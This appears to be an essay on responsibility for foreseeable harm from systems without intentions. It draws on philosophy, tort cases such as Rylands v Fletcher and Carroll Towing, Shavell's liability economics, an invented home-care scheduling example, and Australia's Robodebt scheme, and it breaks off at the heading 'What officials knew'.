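# Responsibility for foreseeable harm from systems that have no intentions

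## What it means to be responsible for a system without intentions

Moral philosophy and tort law, the part of civil law under which injured people claim compensation, both address responsibility for harm from systems without intentions. The systems are machines, formulas and software that predictably leave some people worse off, although nothing in them aims at that result. The people who build, run and use them do have aims, and most disputes are about how much of the harm those people must answer for. The disputes are harder than they need to be because "responsible" has several meanings and speakers switch between them.

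In an invented case, a home-care agency buys a program to schedule the workers who wash, feed and give medicine to old people at home. When staff are short, the program cancels the visits most likely to overrun, because that keeps the largest number of other visits on time. Visits to the frailest clients overrun most, so the program cancels those week after week. It cancels four visits in ten days to an 88-year-old widow who cannot get out of bed alone, and she goes into hospital with dehydration. Nobody wanted this, and the program has no record of which clients are frail.

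Responsibility for the harm can mean five things. The first is causal responsibility. The program caused the harm, together with the staff shortage and the widow's own condition. Causal responsibility carries no criticism; a storm can be responsible for a flood in this sense. The second is a duty to prevent the harm. The agency surely had a duty of care, meaning an obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming certain people, and the program's developer may have had one too. The third is blame, a judgement that someone did wrong and is open to resentment, censure or punishment for it. The fourth is liability, a legal obligation to compensate or to bear a sanction, which can exist without blame. The fifth is a duty to put things right now, by restoring the widow's visits and changing the program.

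A person can be responsible for an outcome in one sense but not in another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They caused it, but blaming them seems doubtful. Vincent (2010), in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, distinguished six senses of the word, starting from stories such as one by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart about a captain who loses his ship. They include cause, duty, liability and the mental capacities a person needs before anyone can hold them responsible. On her account, causing an outcome is never enough to make someone responsible for it, because every outcome has many causes. People's duties determine which of them is responsible.

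Vincent's list omits the duty to put things right, which the political philosopher David Miller calls remedial responsibility. Miller developed the idea for nations rather than firms. Thom Brooks quotes his starting point, that it is "morally intolerable if (remediable) suffering and deprivation are allowed to continue", so somebody must help. To identify who, Miller looks for connections between the sufferer and possible helpers. A thesis by Daniel Dzah lists six: having caused the problem, being morally responsible for it, being responsible for the outcome, having the capacity to help, belonging to the same community, and having benefited. The agency has at least three of these connections to the widow, whether or not anyone deserves blame: it helped cause her illness, can send a carer tomorrow, and gained from a tidier rota.

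### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame for an action only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about what they were doing and what might follow (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, 2018). Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces these two conditions through Hart back to Aristotle.

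Both conditions have a qualification that matters greatly for software. In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a wall button and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. But if he works at the gym and threw away the instruction booklet unread, or walked past a sign explaining what the button does, his ignorance may be his own fault. Most philosophers think that culpable ignorance does not fully excuse a person.

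The handbook chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) describes a driver who knows she has epilepsy, drives anyway, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. She could not control the car during the seizure, but she could have chosen not to drive, and she knew the risk. The chapter takes this to be enough for moral responsibility. Philosophers who believe that autonomous machines create a responsibility gap, where blame seems called for but no one meets the conditions for it, require more control than the driver had.

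The scheduling program meets neither condition. It affects what happens, but it cannot weigh the widow's need against punctuality and choose differently, and it does not understand what a missed visit does to her. Blame would also have no effect on it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* treats the ability to be affected by other people's reactions as necessary for moral responsibility, but not sufficient. A dog feels pain, for example, but nobody holds it responsible when its tail knocks over a vase. The chapter leaves open whether some future machine might qualify. The philosopher P. F. Strawson, whose 1962 essay the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses at length, thought that resentment responds to the attitudes other people show us, which is why an injury done in contempt angers us more than the same injury done by accident. The program has no attitude toward the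 widow for resentment to respond to.

People around the program may meet both conditions. Suppose the developer chose the overrun rule and could have checked which clients lost visits, and a manager at the agency received a weekly list of cancellations and could override them. Either could be to blame, for what they knew or for what they should have found out. Blame is harder to assign when the two conditions fall to different people. Suppose a junior coordinator took three worried calls from the widow's daughter but could not change the rota, while a manager who could change it never heard about the calls. The inquiry then has to turn to whoever arranged the work so that the news never reached the person who could act on it.

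### Intention, and how much a system acts for itself

An intention is a state in which an agent aims at an outcome, as an end or as a means, and adjusts its conduct to reach it. The agency's manager intends to fill the rota. She does not intend the dehydration, because if the widow had somehow stayed well, the manager's plan would have worked just as smoothly and she would have changed nothing. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that an action is something an agent does that is "intentional under some description", a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports as widely shared. The manager intentionally publishes Monday's rota. The same act can also be described as leaving a woman without water, but it was not intentional under that description.

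Agency is the capacity to act. The standard philosophical account ties it to intentional action, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, some beings seem to show real agency without being capable of intentions. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) notes that AI researchers use much weaker conditions for agency than people apply to human beings. It describes functional agency as a matter of degree, ranging from systems that only react to systems that model the results of their actions and adapt.

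A formula is near the bottom of the scale of agency. It turns the same inputs into the same output and does not detect what happens next. A thermostat does slightly more, because it senses the temperature that its own switching has produced. But it cannot revise its setpoint, so *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) places it below the minimum for an agent. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) reaches the same conclusion because a thermostat cannot evaluate alternatives. That paper also cautions that two systems can behave alike but work very differently inside, so behaviour alone does not settle how much agency a system has.

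Unlike a formula, which a person writes, a trained predictor uses a rule that a training process extracts from past data. Its output is an estimate that somebody else must act on. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that a language model trained only to match the patterns of human text is not directed at any goal, while a chess program is, because it prefers winning to losing. "Prefers" here means only that the program selects moves that lead towards winning. Developers usually give language models goals after this initial training, through further training on instructions and human ratings.

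Agentic systems, which pursue goals over many steps and choose their own means, are at the top. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) finds no agreed definition of an AI agent and loosely describes one as a system that can reach a goal without exact directions, can affect the world with little human involvement, and behaves as if it is pursuing an objective. In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) give the example of research agents that choose which sources to trust and how to structure a report, while their users still decide what the report is for. Such systems might even have intentions under some functional definitions of intention.

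For questions of responsibility a rough scale is enough.

| Step | What the system does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Passive thing | Moves or gives way under outside forces | A drifting barge; a reservoir |
| 1. Fixed rule | Applies a rule that it cannot revise | A thermostat; Australia's automated debt scheme |
| 2. Trained predictor | Estimates something from patterns in past data | A hospital risk score |
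| 3. Optimiser | Selects outputs that raise a measured quantity | A social media feed; the home-care scheduler |
| 4. Bounded goal-pursuer | Selects its own moves within one kind of task | An autonomous weapon; driver assistance; a chatbot |
| 5. Agentic system | Pursues goals over many steps and chooses its own means | An AI agent with access to software tools |

The boundaries between the steps are not sharp. A chatbot fits step 4 less well than a weapon does, since it may be little more than a predictor in one product and close to a full agent in another. At higher steps, people leave more of the detailed choices to the system. The home-care scheduler selects which visits to drop, but it will never generate the option of phoning a retired nurse.

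### Harm that a reasonable person would expect

A system with no foresight can still do foreseeable harm, because foreseeability is a standard for the people around it. Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in their position would have seen that kind of harm as a real possibility. Foreseeability is central to negligence, which is failure to take the care a reasonable person would have taken, regardless of intent.

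The leading statement of the foreseeability test in English law is the Privy Council's decision in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), an appeal from New South Wales. Furnace oil had escaped from a ship, the *Wagon Mound*, and fire then damaged a dock. The trial judge found that the company in charge of the ship could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. The dock's owners still won, because an older rule made a careless party liable for every direct consequence, expected or not. The Privy Council rejected both that rule and the negligence claim, holding that liability depends on whether the damage was "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen". The judges also warned against hindsight, writing that "After the event even a fool is wise." The oil had fouled the dock's slipways as well, but they held that this minor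 damage could not make the company liable for the fire.

Lord Reid considered how likely the harm must be in a second case about the same ship, *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty* (1966). He said that a reasonable person may disregard a far-fetched possibility, but needs a valid reason, such as considerable expense, for not removing a risk that is real but small.

The home-care agency has a weak defence on this test. It only had to foresee that people who depend on care visits come to harm without them, which is the reason the agency exists, and not that this woman would become dehydrated in this fortnight. A rule that nobody bedbound misses two visits in a row would probably cost the agency very little. Moral blame may require more than the law does, because philosophers disagree about how specific a person's awareness must be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports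 that some require a belief that this very kind of event might follow, while others require only a belief that someone might get hurt.

### What vulnerability changes

A vulnerable person is someone more likely to suffer harm than the typical person affected, or less able to avoid or repair it. Goodin, in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), argues that our special duties come from other people's vulnerability to us. Parents, doctors and friends owe more than strangers do because particular people are exposed to their choices, and he argues that we have similar duties to anyone whose interests depend heavily on what we do. Vulnerability in this sense is a relation between two parties. The widow is vulnerable to the agency with respect to her health because the agency controls who comes to her door. Goodin says, in a passage quoted in the essay *The Vulnerability Principle*, that the duty falls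 on you in particular because of "your special ability to help" as well as the other person's need.

*Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* contrasts Goodin's view with its main rival, which holds that people acquire special duties only by taking them on, as when they make a promise or sign a contract. Both views give the agency a duty to the widow, since it agreed to provide care. They disagree about the developer, who promised her nothing. Goodin's argument seems right for a developer who designs software for care agencies and knows whose visits depend on it. It is much less clearly right for a developer who sold the same program to plumbers and couriers and never learned that a care agency had bought it.

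Courts have used foreseeability to reach results close to Goodin's. In 1964 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled on the case of a blind man who fell over a long-handled tool that workmen had laid across a pavement to guard a trench. Casemine's *Haley v. London Electricity Board* recounts that the tool was adequate warning for people who could see it, but the man's cane missed it. The judges held that blind pedestrians are a foreseeable part of the public and that a light fence two feet high would have been enough. Courts also take account of a known weakness in one person. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1950), a garage hand who was already blind in one eye lost the other to a flying chip of metal. Although employers did not normally supply goggles for such work, the majority in the House of Lords restored a judgment that his employer, who knew about his eye, should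 have given him some. Even Lord Simonds, who dissented, accepted that the gravity of the injury to this particular man was relevant.

Those cases concern how much care a person must take, while the "eggshell skull" rule concerns how much they must pay after carelessly injuring someone. They owe compensation for all the harm they caused, even if the victim's existing condition made it worse than anyone could have foreseen. *Proximate Cause*, a set of teaching materials on tort law, reprints *Benn v. Thomas*, a 1994 decision of the Iowa Supreme Court. A careless driver hit a van from behind. Loras Benn, who had heart disease, suffered a bruised chest and a broken ankle and died of a heart attack six days later. The jury awarded $17,000 for the injuries and nothing for the death. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not told the jury about the eggshell skull rule.

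This rule is in slight tension with the *Wagon Mound*. The two are usually reconciled by requiring the kind of harm, but not its extent, to be foreseeable. The rule therefore cannot make a careful agency liable merely because its clients are frail. But a negligent agency cannot reduce its liability by arguing that a sturdier woman would have suffered nothing worse than thirst after four missed visits.

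A party can also have to pay for harm without having been careless itself, under either vicarious or strict liability. Vicarious liability makes one party, such as an employer, liable for a wrong done by another acting for it, so the agency could have to pay for a coordinator who ignored the daughter's calls. Strict liability makes a party liable for harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. The judges in the *Wagon Mound* expressly did not consider strict liability, treating it as a separate rule with its own line of cases, which began with water escaping from a reservoir.

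## A barge and a reservoir: negligence and strict liability compared

Negligence and strict liability are the two main rules courts use to decide who pays for accidental harm. Two cases about accidents involving objects with no agency show the difference. In one, a barge sank in New York harbour, and its owner lost part of the compensation because the owner had been careless. In the other, a reservoir drained into a coal mine, and its owners had to pay even though they had not been careless.

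### The barge

On 4 January 1944, the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, was moored at a Manhattan pier with five other barges tied outside it. A tug came to move a different barge, and two men from the tug adjusted the *Anna C*'s lines. Soon after the tug backed away, the lines failed, and all six barges drifted downriver until the *Anna C* hit a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole near the barge's bottom. Two tugs with pumps came to help and could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, whose job was to look after the *Anna C*, had gone ashore twenty-one hours before the barges broke loose.

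In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand divided the loss according to what the bargee could have changed. The bargee could not have stopped the barges breaking loose, because the tug's men would have ignored him, but he could have called for help once the hull was leaking. The owner therefore recovered full damages for the collision but only two-thirds for the sinking. Hand applied his test to a party claiming for damage to its own property, but lawyers now use it mainly to judge defendants.

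Hand reviewed decisions about absent bargees going back to 1843 and found no general rule in them. He proposed that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if it fails to take precautions when B is less than P multiplied by L.

The opinion contains no figures, so suppose that a watchman costs $20 a shift and that a loose barge does $25,000 of damage. In a crowded harbour, one unattended barge in 1,000 breaks loose during a shift. The expected damage is $25, so the owner should pay for the watchman. In a quiet harbour the chance is one in 10,000, the expected damage is $2.50, and the owner may leave the barge unattended unless a storm is forecast. Hand did not want owners to guard barges at all hours, writing that a barge "must not be the bargee's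 prison". The court held only that this barge needed somebody aboard during daylight working hours, in a wartime harbour where tugs were constantly moving barges.

Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so B should be compared with only the harm the precaution would prevent. If a watchman lowered the chance of an accident only from ten in 10,000 to four in 10,000, he would save an average of $15 a shift, less than the $20 he costs.

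### The careless farmer

The English case of *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837) settled whether an owner who honestly misjudges P or L has a defence. Menlove had stacked hay near the edge of his land, and its condition led people to argue about whether it would catch fire. They warned him repeatedly over five weeks. He had insured his stock, and when someone advised him to take the stack down, he said that "he would chance it". He did cut a chimney through the hay, which may have made things worse. The stack heated up and burst into flames, and the fire destroyed his neighbour's cottages.

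Menlove's lawyer argued that the jury should have considered only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his judgement, since nobody should be liable for the misfortune of not being very clever. The judges disagreed. Chief Justice Tindal thought that such a rule would vary from person to person as much as the length of their feet, and he held Menlove to the caution of "a man of ordinary prudence".

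Later in the century the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes gave the best-known defence of this objective standard. He argued that heaven may make allowances for people who are born hasty and clumsy, but their accidents hurt their neighbours as much as deliberate neglect would. Courts should hold everyone to the neighbours' standard, he thought, with exceptions for incapacities that anyone can recognise. For example, a blind man is not at fault for failing to see, and a small child need only be as careful as small children can be.

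Under the objective standard, a person can do their best and still be negligent, so negligence does not always imply blame. Menlove is a poor example of this, because he had heard the warnings and one of the judges thought he was relying on his insurance. The hospital risk score raises the harder question of whether someone deserves blame for a danger they never noticed.

### The reservoir

John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks wanted a reservoir to supply their mill. According to H2O's *Fletcher v. Rylands*, a chapter in an online casebook, everyone agreed that the two men had taken care to choose competent engineers. The engineers found five old shafts under the site, filled with earth, and did not realise that the shafts belonged to an abandoned mine. When water went into the reservoir in December 1860, one of the shafts gave way. The water ran through the old workings and flooded a neighbour's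 coal mine.

The neighbour sued the mill owners, who had not been careless themselves. Lord Cairns, the Lord Chancellor, accepted that the engineer and the contractor had failed to take reasonable care over the shafts. Because both were independent contractors, the law of negligence did not make the mill owners liable for those mistakes.

In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords held the mill owners liable anyway. It adopted Justice Blackburn's rule from the court below, that a person who, for his own purposes, brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". He is excused if the escape was the victim's own fault, or perhaps if it was an act of God. Lord Cairns confined the rule to "non-natural" uses of land. Lord Cranworth said an owner within the rule was liable "however careful he may have been".

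Cranworth explained the rule with two earlier cases about water passing from one mine into a lower one. In the first, the water drained down naturally after the upper owner had dug out his coal, and he owed nothing. In the second, the upper owner pumped up extra water to help his work, and it ran into his neighbour's mine. He had to pay even though he had worked carefully. He had added to the danger for his own benefit, as the mill owners had.

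This rule covers only things likely to do harm if they escape, so it does not make people liable for everything they cause. Blackburn spoke of liability for the "natural and anticipated consequence" of the escape. An owner can be strictly liable without having foreseen the particular leak, but the hazard must be one that people already recognise.

### How carefully, and how often

The usual economic argument for strict liability comes from *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980). The paper separates two choices that affect how much harm a person does: how much care to take each time, and how much of the activity to do. Courts applying negligence look almost entirely at care.

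Suppose one use of a reservoir is worth 10 to its operator. Without precautions, that use causes expected harm of 20 to the neighbours. Precautions costing 3 reduce the expected harm to 9.

| Operator's choice | Operator's gain under negligence | Operator's gain under strict liability | Gain to everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on without precautions | 10 − 20 = −10 | 10 − 20 = −10 | −10 |
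| Carry on with precautions | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 3 − 9 = −2 | −2 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The precautions cost 3 and prevent harm of 11, so omitting them is negligent on Hand's test. An operator who takes them owes nothing for the remaining harm of 9, which falls on the neighbours. He makes a profit of 7 and carries on, although the activity costs society 2 more than it is worth. Under strict liability he would also have to pay for the remaining harm and would lose 2, so he stops.

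Shavell's general version uses *y* for the level of activity, *x* for the level of care, *a(x, y)* for the injurer's benefit after paying for care, and *l(x)* for the expected harm from each unit of activity. Society's total gain is *a(x, y) − y·l(x)*. An injurer under strict liability pays for all the harm, so his own gain is the same expression, and he maximizes it by choosing the care and activity that are best for society. Under negligence he pays nothing once his care meets the legal standard, so he considers only *a* and expands the activity until another unit brings him no benefit. If the reservoir operator could choose among many uses of different value, society would gain only from those worth more than 12 (3 for precautions plus 9 for the remaining harm). Under negligence he would go ahead with every use worth more than 3.

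Courts committed to negligence should usually demand more care than would be ideal if they could also control how much people engage in a dangerous activity. This is partly because expensive precautions discourage the activity.

Courts could in principle treat excessive activity as negligent too, but Shavell doubts that they are competent to, because a judge would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive. The same difficulty applies to anything else courts leave out of the standard of care, such as a company's research into safer technology. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) gives the example of a building firm with an old crane. Under negligence, the firm may keep the crane, since an injured person would struggle to prove that a new one was clearly needed. Under strict liability, the firm pays for accidents whichever crane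 it uses, so it has a reason to buy the safer one.

### What the model assumes

Shavell reaches his result by assuming that people care only about average gains and losses and that the legal system costs nothing to run. He leaves aside how gains and losses are shared between rich and poor. His basic model also assumes that courts judge care accurately and that a strictly liable injurer pays for all the harm.

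Injurers are unlikely to pay for all the harm they cause when the victims are vulnerable, because some victims will be too ill to bring a claim or will never learn what caused their injury. If a third of the harm in the reservoir example never led to a claim, the operator would expect to pay 6 instead of 9. His total costs would be 9, so he would make a profit of 1 and carry on.

The table also leaves out anything the neighbours could do to protect themselves. When victims can affect the risk, strict liability gives them less financial reason to be careful, because they expect full compensation. The usual remedy is a defence of contributory negligence, which in Shavell's model means that a careless victim cannot recover damages. Victims then take care, but they still have no financial reason to expose themselves to the danger less often. In his example, drivers under strict liability drive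 the right amount while pedestrians walk too much. Under negligence, drivers drive too much and pedestrians walk the right amount, because pedestrians bear the losses when a careful driver hits them.

The comparison can reverse when the reservoir's neighbours can also prevent the harm. Suppose they could avoid all of it by moving their goods at a cost of 1, and courts would not call them careless for leaving the goods where they are. Under negligence they face losses of 9, so they move the goods. The operator still spends 3 on precautions, and the total gain is 10 − 3 − 1 = 6. Under strict liability the neighbours leave their goods in place because the operator would have to compensate them, so the operator shuts down and the gain is zero.

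Shavell proves that no liability rule based on the harm and on each side's care can lead both injurers and victims to choose the right level of activity, because each side would have to bear the whole loss. Combining negligence with a tax on the dangerous activity could get both levels right. Where courts can choose only between negligence and strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence, strict liability is better when restraining injurers' activity matters more than restraining victims'. Shavell thinks this helps to explain why the law has long imposed strict liability for keeping wild animals and for unusually dangerous activities, whose victims are mostly people going about their normal lives.

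The same reasoning favours many vulnerable people. The widow in the home-care example has no realistic way to depend less on her carers. But she may also be a customer, and Shavell reaches different conclusions about customers. If customers know how dangerous each seller is, the choice of rule hardly matters, because they treat the danger as part of the price. If they underestimate the danger, they buy too much under negligence, whereas strict liability puts the cost of accidents into the price they see.

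American courts do not apply strict liability everywhere this argument would support it. They generally require the activity to be uncommon as well as dangerous, and have sometimes classed running a dam and transporting hazardous substances as common. Shavell finds no other country with this requirement and thinks it is a mistake. If strict liability is right when only one person in town does something dangerous, it is hard to see why it should be wrong when many people do it and cause more harm. He says English courts read Cairns's "non-natural use" mainly as use that creates an unusually high risk.

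### Whether careful people should have to pay

In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the legal scholar George Fletcher offered a fairness-based explanation for why a careful person owes money to a particular victim, which better incentives do not explain. He compared the risks that two parties impose on each other. Two pilots flying in the same area endanger each other about equally, so one owes the other for a collision only if he was negligent. A pilot also endangers the people in the houses below, who pose no comparable risk to him, so he should pay if his plane crashes into a house, however well he flew.

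Fletcher argues that victims may recover for harm when the risk imposed on them was greater than, and different in kind from, the risks they imposed in return. He bases this principle on an equal right to security from risk. The activity's usefulness to society does not affect the victim's claim, although it may be a good reason to let the activity continue. The reservoir exposed miners to a danger that they did not pose to the mill. Fletcher thinks the decision would have gone the other way in a textile district full of mills and reservoirs.

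Fletcher applies the same principle to a Minnesota case from 1910. A captain kept his ship tied to somebody else's dock for two days because sailing into a storm would have been foolhardy. The court agreed that he had acted reasonably, but the dock's owner still recovered $500 for the damage. Fletcher thinks negligence also fits the principle, because a careless driver imposes more risk on other drivers than they impose on him.

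Even then, Fletcher excuses people who acted under compulsion or could not have known of the danger. In a Utah case, blasting frightened the mother mink on a nearby farm, and they killed 230 of their young. The court refused compensation because nobody would have anticipated this. Fletcher treats this as excusable ignorance, so on his account foreseeability matters under strict liability too.

Fletcher's principle is hard to reconcile with the law on ordinary traffic accidents. Pedestrians do very little to endanger drivers, yet in the United States an injured pedestrian generally has to prove that the driver was negligent. Either the courts are wrong or liability depends on something besides reciprocity. Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no convincing moral reason for the principle and argues that two other considerations override it: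 how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. I expect these considerations to point in opposite directions in the home-care case, because the widow could not avoid the risk but, unlike the miners, was meant to benefit from the activity that harmed her.

In *Responsibility and Fault* (1999), the Oxford legal philosopher Tony Honoré holds that intervening in the world is enough to make someone responsible for what follows. Anyone who acts takes on certain risks, so responsibility can be a matter of luck. Blame and legal liability are further questions. On this view, the mill owners could hardly take credit for the power their reservoir supplied and disown the flood, but showing that they should pay for it takes a further argument.

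Negligence, like strict liability, makes people pay for bad luck, which may seem unfair. Keating's *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck* cites a 1970 American government study, which found that a "good" driver in Washington made at least nine errors in five minutes. Nearly all these errors are harmless. But a driver who makes one just as a child steps off the kerb may owe large damages, while thousands who drove no better owe nothing.

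Ernest Weinrib, a Canadian legal theorist, objects to strict liability on Kantian grounds. He thinks tort law joins two people through a single wrong, so the reason the victim may claim must also be the reason the injurer must pay. Strict liability is based on the victim's loss, whether or not the injurer did anything wrong. Any action might injure somebody, so a duty never to cause injury would leave people with no right to act at all. *Obligations and Outcomes in the Law of Torts* (Gardner 2001) opens with a similar argument by Alan Brudner. *Moral and Legal Responsibility* (1990), a dissertation, adds that unpredictable liability fails to respect people as beings who make choices.

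These objections are strong against liability for every harm a person causes, but weaker against Blackburn's rule, which applies to a recognisable kind of undertaking. Someone planning a reservoir can know that they will have to pay if it bursts, and can insure it, build it elsewhere or give up the idea. Gardner, in *Strict Liability in Private Law*, also argues that blameless actions can have unwelcome moral consequences for the people who perform them, such as a duty to explain themselves. That seems right, though a duty to explain is much less demanding than a duty to pay for a flooded mine.

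Jules Coleman, an American philosopher of law, took a position between these two. He held that justice requires people to repair wrongful losses, and that a loss can be wrongful either because someone acted badly or because they infringed a right while acting permissibly, as the captain did at the dock. Merely causing a loss is not enough, so a defender of the *Rylands* decision has to show that the neighbour had a right not to have his mine flooded. That is fairly easy to show, but it would be much harder to show that a shop has a right not to lose customers to a better one.

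In *The Strict Liability in Fault and the Fault in Strict Liability*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2016) argue that the usual contrast between fault and strict liability is misleading. On their account, negligence, libel and battery are all wrongs, but the law sets such demanding standards that people can commit them while doing their honest best, as Menlove would have done had he been dim but conscientious. They find liability without any wrong only in the narrow area of abnormally dangerous activities. If they are correct, a court that finds negligence tells the victim that somebody wronged her, which matters to some families as much as the money, while a court that orders a careful blaster to pay does not. Gregory Keating replied in the Fordham Law Review that certain strict liability torts do not fit their account of wrongs.

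### Whose losses count

Hand defined L as the gravity of the injury. Measuring it by lost earnings instead makes his test unfair to people who earn little or nothing. Suppose a staircase has one user, and a handrail costing $100 a year would lower that person's annual risk of death by 1 in 10,000. If the user is a worker with $1.5 million of future earnings, the rail prevents an expected loss of $150 a year, so the landlord should install it. For a low-paid worker with $600,000 of future earnings, the expected loss is only $60, and the landlord may leave the stairs as they are. The same is true for a retired or severely disabled tenant with no future earnings, whose expected loss is zero.

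Hand's formula does not require courts to measure the gravity of an injury by the victim's income. In the case of the one-eyed garage worker, English judges gave weight to how badly an injury would affect him. A court or company could value every life equally and give separate weight to pain, lost independence and the loss of a person's only carer. The danger is that they may rely on earnings because earnings are easier to look up than these other losses.

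Strict liability does not solve the problem, because the operator still responds to the damages it expects to pay. Suppose the reservoir's neighbours are poor and courts value their losses at a quarter of the true figure. The expected harm then counts as 5 instead of 20 without precautions, and as 2.25 instead of 9 with them. Precautions costing 3 appear to prevent only 2.75 of harm, so omitting them is not negligent. Under strict liability the operator nets 5 without precautions and 4.75 with them. Under both rules, therefore, it runs the reservoir without precautions, and society loses a net 10.

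Fletcher's theory does better at deciding whether a victim is owed compensation, since her right to it depends on the risks the parties impose and not on her income. But a court still has to decide how much to award her, and it can make the same mistake there by basing the amount on her income.

### When the harm is regular and known

Unlike a barge, which sinks once, a service that runs every day causes harm at a rate its operator can learn. Suppose the home-care agency adopts a rule against missing two visits in a row to anyone who is bedbound, and then finds that about three clients a month still go into hospital after a single missed visit.

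Under negligence, this knowledge alone does not make the agency liable. A court would ask whether it had missed a reasonable precaution, such as telephoning every client whose visit the program cancels. If no further precaution was worth its cost, the three clients bear their own losses, and so do the next three. But the agency's records also change what counts as reasonable, because they replace a guess about P with a measured figure and may reveal a cheap precaution that nobody thought of at the start. If a reasonable operator would have read the records, leaving them unread is no defense.

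Under strict liability, the agency would pay for harm even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. The European Union now applies a version of this rule to defective software. Clients would not have to prove what the agency should have done differently, which would help them because they cannot see how it plans its rota. The agency would also have a reason to look for precautions that no court would think to require.

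Strict liability would also give the agency a reason to reduce its activity, which could hurt the people the rule is supposed to protect. Clients receive much of the benefit of home care, whereas the reservoir benefited its operator. An agency that receives a fixed fee for each visit cannot raise its price to cover compensation, and the cheapest way to avoid paying may be to turn away the frailest applicants. Strict liability would work better if the fee rose with the client's needs, or if the agency had a duty to accept those applicants.

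## Australia's automated debt scheme: a fixed rule and many officials

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing it money. Officials had designed the scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover welfare benefits from people who had earned more than they reported. Following a fixed rule, its computer divided a sum, compared the result with another figure and issued a demand. People had made every choice that mattered, but those choices were spread among many officials in two departments, under several ministers.

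### How the rule produced false debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, so that people get help in the fortnights when they have no work. The tax office holds employers' figures, which may cover a whole year. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had for years compared those figures with the earnings people had reported. Where the two differed most, a compliance officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year.

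Robodebt removed most of that work. The department sent people the employer's figure and told them to explain the difference online. If they did not reply, could not explain it, or agreed that the figure was right, the program spread the earnings evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer gave, often the whole year. The department then treated the average as the person's real income in each fortnight.

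Suppose a casual worker earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, when she draws benefits. She reports all of this correctly. Her income for the year is $26,000, which averages to $1,000 a fortnight. Suppose also that a simplified benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. She was entitled to the full $500 in each fortnight she did not work, but averaging makes it appear that she was entitled to only $50. She therefore appears to have been overpaid by $450 in each of 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in all. A 10 per cent penalty of the kind the department attached to these debts brings the demand to $6,435, although she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her pay in the fortnights she worked, but this does not reduce the debt because she claimed no benefits then.

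Another worker earns $1,000 every fortnight but conceals her wages and draws the full benefit in 13 fortnights. She does owe $5,850, and her tax record shows the same $26,000. No calculation from the annual total can distinguish the two women, so somebody has to look at payslips. Under Robodebt the recipient had to find the payslips, sometimes from jobs she had held five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months.

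The fault was more in the averaging rule than in the automation. Human Services used averaging in a manual version of the program from July 2015, and in 2017 it restored a manual step before each averaged debt. Staff applied the same arithmetic under both arrangements, so averaged debts continued. Automation increased the scale, and from September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files it had once reviewed in a year.

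### Who received the demands

Averaging is accurate for people with steady pay all year, who rarely need benefits. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the Royal Commission, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that it suits students especially badly, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. By late January 2017 the department had raised debts calculated by averaging against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

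Many of them had never replied. The department wrote to old addresses and to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked. It also left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people towards the website. The mental health charity SANE argued that many recipients with severe mental illness could not have understood the demand, let alone gathered the evidence to contest it.

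The department tried to identify people who needed help using "vulnerability indicators" on their files. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) reports that these gave little protection. Officials decided that indicators for released prisoners and for people with heavy caring responsibilities were irrelevant to debt reviews. For at least part of the scheme, they offered a staff-assisted review only to people whose indicator was still current.

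Two mothers gave evidence to the Royal Commission about sons who had died by suicide after being pursued under the scheme. Human Services had known since September 2015 that one of the men had anxiety and depression and had reported suicidal thoughts, and the Commission considered that his file should have had an indicator. It linked a third death to a letter sent in 2017 and was confident that there had been others, but it could not count them. RMIT's fact check *No evidence to show Robodebt caused more than 2,000 deaths* explains why a claim of that many deaths is false. Staff could see the distress. Riotact reported that a former social worker told the inquiry she had dealt in one day with ten people openly contemplating suicide because of a notice.

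### What officials knew

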